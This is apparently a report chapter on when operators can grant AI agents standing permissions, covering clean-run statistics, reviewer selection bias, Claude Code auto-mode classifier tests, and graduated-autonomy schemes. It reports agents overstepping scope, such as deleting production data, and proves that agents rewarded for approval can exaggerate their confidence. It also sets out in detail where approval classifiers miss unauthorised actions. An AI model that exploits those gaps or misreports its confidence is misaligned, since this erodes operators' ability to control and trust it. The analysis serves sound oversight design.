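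The reset rule grants a permission after 149 uses in a row without a failure, so the timing of a failure matters a great deal. An agent whose only failure comes on its 10th use needs 159 uses in all, whereas one that fails on its 148th needs 297. Timing makes no difference to the Bayesian record. The reset rule also discards bad history along with good. If an agent's tenth failure comes on its 500th use and its next 149 uses are clean, the reset rule grants the permission. The Bayesian record still counts all ten failures and puts the chance that the agent is within the limit at about 75%, which is too low to grant the permission.

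Taneja and Weber keep the reset partly because anyone can replay their ledger by counting, but an auditor could check a Bayesian record of this kind just as easily, since it needs only two totals, uses and failures. The better argument for a reset is that a failure often leads someone to change the agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. Uses from before a change should therefore count for less, but if nobody has changed the agent after a failure, there is no reason to discard the earlier uses.

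The Bayesian approach has its own difficulty, which is justifying the starting beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini show that for an assessor who starts with almost no opinion, a failure-free period gives an even chance that the next period of the same length will also be failure-free. After 149 clean merges, such an assessor would put the chance of a bad merge in the next 149 at about 50%. Starting with more confidence would give a more favorable forecast, but that confidence needs its own justification. In one of their examples, an assessor who can test for a thousand hours and wants to claim a median of a million hours before failure essentially has to believe the claim before testing.

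### What a log of approved actions measures

All these calculations assume that the log records the agent's own performance, but during the trial a clerk checks the agent's refunds before they reach the payment system. Suppose 5% of the refunds the agent proposes are wrong and the clerk stops nine out of ten of those. Only about 0.5% of the refunds that go through will be wrong, and the retailer may conclude that the agent meets its limit. If it then removes the clerk, the failure rate will rise about tenfold, to 5%.

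This is a selection problem, because the log covers the agent and the reviewer together, and granting the permission removes the reviewer. Taneja and Weber say they can bound the failure rate under review, but the operator needs the rate without review, and they know of no way to get from one to the other using the ledger alone.

The retailer can easily close some of the gap by counting every refund the clerk rejects or corrects as a failure by the agent. Taneja and Weber's ledger already does this for rejections, by resetting the count. If the clerk caught every mistake, an unbroken run of approvals would then be an accurate record of the agent, so Taneja and Weber are slightly too hard on their own method. Their criticism fits logs that list only the actions that went ahead.

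Mistakes that a clerk approves are harder to deal with because the log records them as successes. They may be common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who had to approve an agent's actions one by one allowed 40.3% of the overreaching actions they were prompted about. If the retailer's clerk catches only 60% of wrong refunds, an agent that fails 0.5% of the time appears to fail 0.3% of the time. The clean run must therefore lengthen from 598 to 998.

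To find the clerk's real figure, the retailer could have a second person re-examine a random sample of approved refunds from scratch. It can't rely on complaints, because customers rarely report being refunded too much.

Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem, because a test driver who takes the wheel prevents the crash that would have counted as a failure. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes one way to deal with it. After each takeover, Waymo simulates the next few seconds as if the driver had not intervened, and looks for collisions and near misses. Little of the scenario has to be invented, because the behaviour of the car and other road users is real up to the takeover.

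It is even easier to infer what a rejected refund would have done. If the clerk rejects a 400 dollar refund for a 40 dollar lamp, we know that approving it would have overpaid the customer by 360 dollars. The outcome of a rejected step in a long website repair is less certain, because the agent might have noticed its error on the next step and undone it.

### Where trials can come from

Supervised use is only one source of trials, and the retailer can get others more cheaply or more safely.

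| Source of trials | Main cost | What it can count | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation in a copy of the shop | Building the copy, then cents per trial | Failures in any situation the designers include, such as deletions and broken tools | How often those situations arise |
| Adversarial tests | Skilled testers' time | Ways to make the agent fail | The failure rate in ordinary use |
| Proposals logged but not executed | Comparing them with the clerk's own decisions | The agent's first action on real requests | What the agent does once a call succeeds or fails |
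| Supervised use | 25 cents a refund, and a delay for the customer | Whole tasks with real consequences | Mistakes that the clerk approves |

The clean-run formula needs trials that resemble ordinary use. Littlewood and Strigini say that any prediction from tests requires test cases that are statistically representative of what the program will meet in operation. Adversarial tests are deliberately unrepresentative. If testers trick the agent into 30 wrong refunds out of 100, it doesn't follow that 30% of ordinary refunds will be wrong. A hundred failed attacks shouldn't count towards the 598 either. Littlewood and Strigini regard the stress testing of software mainly as an aid to debugging, and an operator can likewise use adversarial tests to find and fix faults before starting to count trials.

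A simulation can be representative if the retailer draws its cases from real requests, but someone still has to check that the simulated shop behaves like the real one. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a similar check for cars. Waymo drives on closed courses partly to confirm that its simulator is accurate, for instance that a simulated car brakes as hard as a real one. It does not believe that either simulation or driving alone provides enough information to decide that a car is ready. The retailer could replay a few hundred real returns in its simulated shop and see whether the agent makes the same decisions.

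Agents' proposals should be logged without being executed more often than they are now. The clerk settles each refund as usual, without seeing what the agent proposed, and software compares the two decisions afterwards. Nobody has filtered the agent's proposals, which removes much of the selection problem, and a bad proposal does no harm. The retailer pays for a second opinion only where the clerk and the agent disagree, though it should also check some cases where they agree, since both may be wrong. This works well for refunds, which take a single call, but badly for merges, because an agent repairing a website needs to see the result of each step before it can choose the next.

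The statistical half of premise 3 holds for refunds. The retailer handles thousands of them and was already going to pay a clerk to check them, so 598 supervised refunds cost it almost nothing extra.

### One failure in a million

For some actions, one failure in 200 is far too many. An operator might want each command to have at most a one-in-a-million chance of destroying its production database. The formula then requires about three million clean trials. If a clerk took half a minute to review each one, the review would take 25,000 hours and cost 750,000 dollars. At sixty deletions per trial period, the retailer would need 50,000 periods.

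Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considered aircraft systems with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years when testing one copy of the system, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. The international safety standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

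Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years of continuous driving at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. It would take even longer for safer cars, because there would be fewer deaths to count.

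A decade later, Waymo has nearly reached the first of those totals, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. But Waymo drove these miles after it had permission to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. By Kalra and Paddock's standard, it is only now gathering enough evidence to have justified that permission.

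A strong overall record also did not settle what the cars should be allowed to do. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. They can still use surface streets. The state had split one permission into two action classes, and Waymo's comparison with human driving covers only miles on surface streets. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), researcher Bryan Reimer warns that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by a system that no longer exists. An agent whose model changes every few months has the same problem, and may never complete three million trials on a single model.

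Simulation partly solves this problem. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that act rarely but engineers can test quickly. In their example, a system that receives one input a month could get the necessary testing in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. An agent that deletes accounts is a system of this kind. At two cents a trial, three million simulated deletions would cost $60,000, which a large company might pay.

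A person or program still has to judge whether the agent acted correctly in each of the three million trials. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but wrote that the doubt was now whether the test set-up and the judge of correctness could be trusted. If a judging program wrongly passes one bad deletion in ten, it can hide many failures, and three million more trials with the same program will not find them.

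### Actions that no record can unlock

Taneja and Weber reply that a track record should never earn an agent permission for such actions, because they can't be undone, however clean the record. They always require a person for 13 classes of action, including destructive commands, reading credentials, running code from a remote source, changing access rights, deploying software and deleting a repository. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system in which AI agents help scientists run computing workflows, has a milder rule. By default, its agents must ask before they submit a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands. But the user can switch to an "autopilot" mode, in which the agents don't ask for any confirmation.

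A fixed rule is right for deleting a production database. No operator will ever have enough trials to justify permission, and people given a formula that seems to offer a route to it may be tempted to settle for a few dozen clean uses. The rule is too broad for deployments, because Taneja and Weber set the cutoff by severity rank and a severe action isn't always permanent. A team that deploys fifty times a day, and can restore the previous version within a minute, would collect 598 clean deployments in twelve days.

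A fixed rule also hands the decision to a person, who has no record of three million deletions without an error either. If the retailer's clerks wrongly delete one account in 1,000, an agent could show that it is no worse by completing 2,995 deletions without an error. That is still a lot, but a large retailer could reach it. Regulators and developers judge self-driving cars against human drivers in much the same way.

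An agent and a clerk together are probably safer than either alone, though by less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Littlewood and Strigini report that when engineers ran two independently written versions of a program side by side, reliability improved much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. Similarly, two customers with the same name and address could mislead both the agent and the clerk.

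Where an operator can change an action, doing so usually takes less work than collecting evidence about it. The retailer could have the agent move an account into a holding area, and have separate software erase it after thirty days. That software can be assessed on a different kind of evidence. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) propose combining an assessor's confidence that a program contains no faults with a failure-free run to predict how the program will behave. An assessor could have that confidence in a few dozen lines of code that only wait thirty days and erase an account, though not in a language model.

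A wrong deletion would then cost as much as restoring the account, if someone notices in time. If restoring it costs $10 and confirming a deletion beforehand costs 50 cents, the tolerable failure rate is 5%, and showing that the agent meets it takes 59 deletions without an error. The retailer has 60, but if 55 of those were test accounts, only five count and it needs another 54.

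## How well people, classifiers and agents judge an action

An agent builds most of its record while someone approves its calls one at a time. The approver protects the retailer from bad refunds, but any mistake the approver misses goes into the log as a success. The approver can be a person or a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each call. A company can also ask the agent how confident it is and approve the call if the answer is high enough.

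### People who approve one command at a time

Anthropic compared how well people and a classifier judge actions before it made automatic approval the default in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding sessions in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran even if approved.

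Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person check the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers rejected 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to catch.

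People also did worse as sessions went on. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less at stake than a developer whose work is at risk. In the experiment on user-written policies described earlier, people stopped about 60% of overreaching actions, so how well people judge actions depends on the set-up. Even so, a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to explain by the testers' lower stakes alone.

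In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts concern safe, routine commands. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands. A plan describes the work as a whole, which the user is well placed to judge. The 39% figure doesn't measure how often users notice danger, since they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

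Many users skip some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. For these users, the realistic alternative to a classifier is often no review.

If the approver is inattentive, it takes many more clean actions to show that an agent is reliable. The retailer's target of 598 clean refunds assumes a clerk who catches every mistake. If the clerk catches only 13.6% of mistakes, the retailer needs about 4,400, and if the clerk catches 5%, about 12,000. The checks also prevent fewer losses. If each check costs 25 cents and each refund puts up to 50 dollars at risk, a clerk who catches 13.6% of mistakes saves more than the checks cost only if the agent gets more than 3.7% of refunds wrong.

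A refund clerk probably does better than this, because comparing a refund with an order is easier than working out what a shell command will do. The retailer can test this by copying the vendor's method and adding refunds it knows to be wrong to the clerk's queue.

### What the classifier receives and decides

Claude Code's automatic approval, called auto mode, is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design.

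Many calls never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project, because users can review those edits through version control. Claude Code also follows narrow rules the user has written, but ignores broad ones, such as permission to run any Python command. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

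In the original design, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one can't influence the verdict. It also removes the tools' output, because attackers can plant instructions there. The classifier checks each call against more than twenty rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and what the user asked for. One rule covers searching for credentials the user never mentioned, which is what PocketOS's agent did before it deleted the database.

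The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length, but only about calls the first flagged. If the second stage also blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks a person.

Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of calls.

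| Test | Calls | Error rate, first stage alone | Error rate, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls from staff sessions, wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions, missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the needless blocks, but it also allows some dangerous calls that the first stage had caught. The test included only 52 real overreaching actions, so the classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. These were actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

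In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every rewrite outweighed the benefits. Anthropic warns that auto mode is not a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

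Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm the agent did in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

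This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers. Users chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on what the safety system flags. If it flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the 2.4% would fall even if auto mode were no safer.

In an outside red-team exercise, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

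### A test with an 81% miss rate

An independent test produced a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files, varying how clearly each request named its target. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were unauthorised. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81.0%).

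The difference from Anthropic's 17% comes largely from different definitions of an unauthorised action. Ji and colleagues fixed the permitted targets for each request in advance. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on the development queue, the permitted targets are that user's jobs on that queue with that ticket number. An action is unauthorised if it affects anything else, even if the mistake is harmless or natural. Anthropic used 52 actions that a person had already recognised as going too far.

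The classifier also lacked information it would need to apply this definition. The test included jobs named job-dev-4812-a and job-dev-4812-s, and the agent had to leave the second alone. An agent can look up who owns each job, but Anthropic removes the results of such searches before passing the call to the classifier, so a command that cancels the wrong job looks like any other cancellation. The miss rate was 94.4% for requests about a single named target and 77.6% for requests about a loosely described group, although Ji and colleagues caution that part of this difference reflects the mix of tasks.

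Finally, 51 of the 115 misses were file edits that never went to the classifier. In the test, a file inside the project stood in for a storage service, so removing an entry from it counted as deleting the stored object. Agents made these edits when they couldn't find the usual command. With a real storage service, editing a local file would normally delete nothing, so the 81% overstates the danger for projects that use one. Letting file edits skip the classifier is still a real gap for projects whose files directly control live systems.

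Excluding the file edits, the classifier missed 64 of 91 unauthorised actions, or 70.3%. It also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it checked. Ji and colleagues say that their results do not contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests covered very different kinds of work. Their test used one model and the classifier as it stood in April. Anthropic has since given the classifier more context, including whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes to code.

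The retailer's agent could easily make the same kind of mistake by refunding order 521 instead of order 512. A classifier that can't look up orders has little chance of catching this, and a better classifier with the same information would not help much. The token described earlier, which allows a refund only on order 512, would always block the wrong refund.

Better evidence helps in other cases too. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier on 682 coding tasks in which carelessly carrying out a reasonable-looking request could do harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of them. When they replaced the classifier with Caper, which judges commands by their effects, and kept the same agent and approving model, harm fell to 10.0%. On tasks where a harmless-looking command concealed the damage, it fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

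Real effects were also more useful to the approving model than predicted ones. When the model had to predict what a command would do, it prevented slightly more harm than Caper but blocked as many of the harmless twin tasks as it had with no information about effects. Caper took about three seconds to approve a typical command.

### Asking the agent

If an agent could predict which cases it was likely to get wrong, the retailer could send those to a clerk and let the agent handle the rest.

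Agents don't seem to become more careful by themselves as the stakes rise. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) switched off approval and tested five combinations of model and agent software on 2,208 versions of routine operations requests. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would affect a shared or production system. They asked more questions when the target was unclear, but they still often guessed. Of the runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% ended with the right action and nothing more when the request clearly named its target, compared with only 8.6% when the target was vaguest.

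How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on the model and the software around it. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, compared with 38.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 in the same software. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own software but 10.5% in another company's. An operator can't assume an agent that asked sensible questions in one product will do so in another.

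Agents also miss some of the damage when they are shown a summary of their changes. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a system that gives the agent this summary after each command and lets it undo the changes. On the tasks with concealed damage, the agent undid changes in 66 of 102 runs, but 35.3% of runs still ended in harm. With Caper, where a separate model judges the changes before they become permanent, 7.8% of runs ended in harm.

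Asking a model to rate its confidence as a number is not much better. In *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench*, Sharma, Sharma and Sharma (2026) asked several models how confident they were in their answers to medical, financial and general questions, and had another model judge the answers. The larger GPT-OSS 20B was consistently overconfident. Smaller models were often underconfident, or their confidence was off by different amounts in different subjects.

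TrustBench, a verification system, corrects a model's stated confidence by learning how often the model is right at each confidence level. If a model is right only 70% of the time when it claims 90% confidence, TrustBench treats its 90% as 70%. Corrected confidence alone reduced harmful actions only slightly. When TrustBench also checked the answers for problems such as missing citations or outdated information, harm fell to between 10% and 13% of its original level. Checks designed for one subject worked less well on another, where the harm rate was 25% to 35% higher. These "actions" came from question-answering benchmarks, so the results provide little direct evidence about actions such as refunds or deletions.

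### Training an agent to predict failure

Confidence can improve with training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in a text-based simulation, text adventure games and a simulated online shop. At each step, the agent states its confidence *c* that the whole attempt will succeed. Once the attempt ends, *Y* is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and each step earns a calibration reward of

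1 − (*c* − *Y*)².

On average, this reward is highest when *c* equals the true chance of success, so an agent that succeeds 20% of the time does best by reporting 20%.

Hathidara measured how often an agent was more confident in a step from a successful attempt than in a step from a failed one. Guessing would give 50%. Training on recorded attempts raised the figure from 46–58% to 68–85%. When the agent trained by performing household tasks itself, the average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to 5–12.

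Much of the improvement in that gap came from the agent learning that it usually failed, as its average confidence dropped from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, which is a more useful result for an operator.

The agent mainly became better at recognising which tasks it would fail. On the household tasks, it did not get detectably better at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task, though it did early in the text adventures. An operator who keeps a record for each action class already knows which kinds of task the agent tends to fail, so the agent's confidence would add most if it helped identify the one bad refund among a thousand ordinary ones. Hathidara found the least evidence for this ability.

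### Why an agent may overstate its confidence

Even an agent that can estimate its chance of success may not report the estimate honestly. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent can't always be as helpful as possible while also reporting its true confidence and acting without a person, if the following premises hold.

1. The agent knows its chance of success, and the operator does not.
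2. The operator approves actions according to the confidence the agent reports.
3. For some tasks, the most helpful action has a true chance of success below the approval threshold.

An agent can still have any two of the three properties. It can choose the most helpful action and report its confidence honestly, but then a person has to handle the doubtful tasks. It can choose the most helpful action and exaggerate its confidence to get approval. Or it can be honest and act alone by choosing a safer but less helpful action, if there is one.

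The impossibility follows almost directly from the premises, since an honest agent whose confidence is below the threshold won't get approval. Most operators would also be happy with the first option, an agent that asks when it is unsure. The more worrying result concerns training and requires a fourth premise, that the agent is rewarded for both accurate confidence and getting its actions approved.

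Suppose the agent's true chance of success is *p*, the approval threshold is *t*, and the penalty for inaccurate confidence is the square of the error. If both rewards have equal weight and an approved action is worth *R*, the agent gains by exaggerating whenever

*R* > (*t* − *p*)².

With a threshold of 95% and *R* = 0.05, an agent with an 80% chance of success does better by claiming 95%, because the penalty is 0.15² = 0.0225, which is less than *R*. At 70% the penalty is 0.0625, which is more than *R*, so the agent does better by reporting its true chance. The operator would therefore see claims of 95% for tasks whose true chance of success was as low as 73%.

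An operator can detect exaggeration by comparing the agent's stated confidence with its results. Lovén and colleagues derive a bound under which 267 results are enough to detect an exaggeration of 15 percentage points, with a 5% risk of error in either direction. Detecting an exaggeration of 5 points takes up to 2,397 results. The operator would therefore need a long record before trusting the agent's confidence, which removes much of the reason to ask for it.

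The usual test of calibration can also miss uninformative reports. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of success on half its tasks and 91% on the other half, and always reports 95%. It succeeds 95% of the time, so its reports look accurate, but the operator can't use them to choose which tasks to check. Lovén and colleagues' proof therefore requires the agent to report the true chance of success on each task.

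Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how developers train the agent. In Hathidara's training, confidence had no effect on what the agent could do, so the agent gained nothing by exaggerating it. If a developer trained the same agent to complete tasks behind an approval threshold, it could gain by exaggerating. As one remedy, Lovén and colleagues propose separating the roles. The retailer could get its confidence estimate from a second model whose training doesn't reward approval.

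### A threshold that rises with severity

However the retailer gets its estimate, it should demand more confidence for more serious actions. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, state this as a formal rule. An agent may take action *a* alone only if

Pr(*a* is authorised) ≥ α(severity of *a*),

where the threshold α never falls as severity rises. Authorised here means that the action matches the request, rests on acceptable evidence, follows the permitted method and is within the agent's authority. An agent might be certain that a refund is correct and still lack the authority to issue it.

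Armesto and Kolb don't say how high the threshold should be, but the retailer can derive it from the tolerable failure rates it has already worked out from costs. A rate of 0.5% for refunds of up to 50 dollars means the agent's confidence should be at least 99.5% before it issues one alone. By the same reasoning, a 10 dollar refund needs 97.5%, a 500 dollar refund 99.95%, and an action that could cost 100,000 dollars 99.99975%.

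A fixed threshold of 99% would unnecessarily send many $10 refunds to a clerk and let through far too many $500 ones. In Hathidara's experiments on household tasks, the steps with the highest confidence led to success at most 66% of the time, too low even for a $10 refund. Where a mistake could cost $100,000, the retailer could never collect enough results to check the agent's claim.

The same reasoning applies to classifiers. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, auto mode became stricter on production systems, but not much more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its rate of wrongly blocking authorised actions rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation in such cases instead of refusing.

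An operator could do this with Anthropic's two stages by sending a person every production call that the first stage flags, without letting the second stage clear any. On Anthropic's figures, that would reduce missed overreach from 17% to 6.6% if the person judged every flagged call correctly. An agent that made twenty ordinary production calls a day would cause about two needless prompts a day, few enough for someone to read properly.

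### Choosing a judge for each action

The retailer can combine these judges with fixed rules as follows.

| Action | Judge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund under 50 dollars | A rule that checks the order and amount | Software can check both exactly, and the agent's record is good |
| Refund above 500 dollars | A clerk who has the order on screen | There are few of them, and each mistake is expensive |
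| Routine shell command | A classifier, with the command's effects where possible | There are too many for people to read |
| Merge or deployment | A person for the plan and the finished change, a classifier for the commands in between | People seem to examine plans more closely than commands |
| Deletion of a customer's account | A person who has the customer's details and request | Deletions are rare and hard to undo |

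Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. People missed 86% of dangerous commands in one study, but they were clicking through routine prompts in the middle of other work. Someone responsible for a production system can examine one change at a time and knows what it is meant to do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* also supports human review of these changes, since agents exceeded the scope of the request in 60% to 77% of runs involving live deployments or shared infrastructure, and in no more than 38% for any other kind of work.

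For any of these actions, it is safest to use the agent's confidence only to add checks, not to remove them. A clerk can look at a 30 dollar refund if the agent is unsure about it, but a person should confirm an account deletion even if the agent is certain. An agent that exaggerates its confidence could still avoid some of the extra checks, but not the ones the retailer always requires.

The log should also record who or what approved each call. If the retailer moves approvals from a clerk to a classifier halfway through a trial, it should measure how many mistakes each catches before adding their approvals together.

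## Raising, lowering and withdrawing permissions over time

The retailer also needs rules for when to widen, narrow or withdraw a standing permission (the second half of premise 5). Published rules mostly treat the agent like a new employee, who starts with little freedom and earns more.

### From intern to principal

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), from a security industry body, turns this idea into four ascending levels. An intern agent only observes and reports. A junior agent recommends actions and carries them out once a person approves. A senior agent carries out approved types of action alone, such as automated refunds within limits, and notifies people afterwards. A principal agent works alone across a whole domain and passes only unusual cases to a person.

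| Promotion to | Time at the level below | Accuracy | Security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 2 weeks | No requirement | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit |
| Senior | 4 weeks | Above 95% | Junior's tests plus penetration testing |
| Principal | 8 weeks | Above 99% | Senior's tests plus adversarial testing |

Every promotion has five gates. The performance gate covers the time and accuracy in the table and the agent's availability. The agent must also pass the security tests, show measurable business value, have no critical incidents at its current level, and get sign-off from its owners. Promotion to principal also requires a risk committee's approval. The Alliance's follow-up paper, *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (June 2026), keeps the same four levels.

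Different actions need different accuracy thresholds. A 95% threshold for issuing refunds would allow 50 wrong ones in 1,000. At up to 50 dollars each, those could cost the retailer 2,500 dollars, ten times what it would pay a clerk to check all 1,000. Even a 99% threshold would allow ten, twice as many as the retailer can tolerate. But 95% would be about right for moving accounts into a thirty-day holding area, where mistakes are easy to reverse.

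The framework also measures a junior agent's accuracy by how many of its recommendations people accept. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, so an agent could pass this gate simply because its reviewers approve out of habit. Suppose reviewers accept every good proposal and reject 13.6% of bad ones, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's study. They would then reject only 4.5% of the proposals from an agent that is wrong a third of the time, and the agent would qualify for promotion to senior. The Alliance names approval fatigue as a risk at this level, but none of the five gates includes a test of the reviewers.

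The minimum times are set in weeks, so they don't guarantee a minimum number of uses. In eight weeks, a refund agent may handle thousands of cases, while a deletion agent may handle only twenty. By the clean-run formula, twenty deletions without a failure rule out only failure rates above 14%.

### A level for each action

A bigger problem is that an agent has a single level for all its actions. The retailer's agent made 21 mistakes in 4,260 calls, so its overall accuracy of 99.5% meets the standard for a principal, even though it gets 9% of its merges wrong.

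The framework requires a list of permitted actions and a cap on each transaction, so the retailer could leave deletions off the list. But the gates don't require an agent's record to include the actions that a promotion frees it to take. An agent that became a senior by issuing refunds could start deleting accounts as soon as someone added deletion to its list.

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a similar set of permission tiers based on a single score. Software scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each; and efficiency for 15%. An agent that keeps its score at 96 or more enters the top tier, where it has full access and people only audit its work afterwards.

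If accuracy is the percentage of tasks done correctly, an agent that gets 16% of them wrong can reach that tier by scoring perfectly on everything else, since 0.25 × 84 + 75 = 96. AWS sets a separate minimum for safety, so a good average can't make up for a poor safety score, but it sets no minimum for accuracy. The sample is also small. Even 100 actions without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

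Two bloggers have proposed permission ladders with a separate level for each class of action. In *Trust Graduation Protocol*, by gomissionai, software records evidence and sets a tier for each class, and actions with outside effects stay behind explicit gates. *Earned, Not Configured*, by shyanming, proposes lowering the level of one class at a time when something goes wrong.

The owner can set the maximum permission for each action based on the stakes alone. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions this way, by impact and reversibility, into those an agent takes alone, those it reports and those a person must approve. The agent's record then determines how much of the maximum it gets. For the retailer, the result might look like this.

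| Action class | Level now | Evidence needed to rise | Highest level allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund under 50 dollars | Acts alone | Already at the top | Acts alone |
| Refund of 50 to 500 dollars | Recommends | 5,990 refunds without a mistake | Acts and notifies |
| Merge into a side branch | Recommends | A better agent, then 149 merges without a mistake | Acts and notifies |
| Merge into the live website's branch | Recommends | Not open to promotion | Recommends |
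| Erase an account | Recommends | Not open to promotion | Recommends |

Medicine has a precedent for this. In 2005, the Dutch educator Olle ten Cate proposed that supervisors entrust trainee doctors with one professional activity at a time. Programmes that adopted the idea typically use five levels for each activity. The trainee first watches, then acts under direct supervision, then with a supervisor within reach, then alone, and finally supervises others.

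Studies of trainees support judging activities separately. For *Readiness of US General Surgery Residents for Independent Practice* (2017), Brian George and colleagues had 444 surgeons rate the performance of 536 trainees in 10,130 operations. They estimated that a typical trainee in the last week of training had a 90.5% chance of being rated competent on an average core procedure, but less than an 80% chance on the harder ones. Completing the programme still qualified trainees to practise across the whole field.

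Supervisors consider the trainee as well as the activity. Tara Kennedy and colleagues found in 2008 that supervising doctors judged whether a trainee was truthful, conscientious and aware of their own limits. A hospital would not let a dishonest trainee continue with simple procedures just because those had gone well. Likewise, the retailer should not let an agent that hides its mistakes keep permission for simple actions just because it has done them well.

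### When to take a permission back

The Alliance's announcement has little on demotion beyond a rule that any significant incident automatically demotes a principal. RuleMesh, which sells compliance software, gives fuller rules in *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026). By its account, an agent drops to intern after one critical incident, whatever its level, and loses one level after three minor incidents in the same evaluation period. If the underlying model changes, the evaluation starts again.

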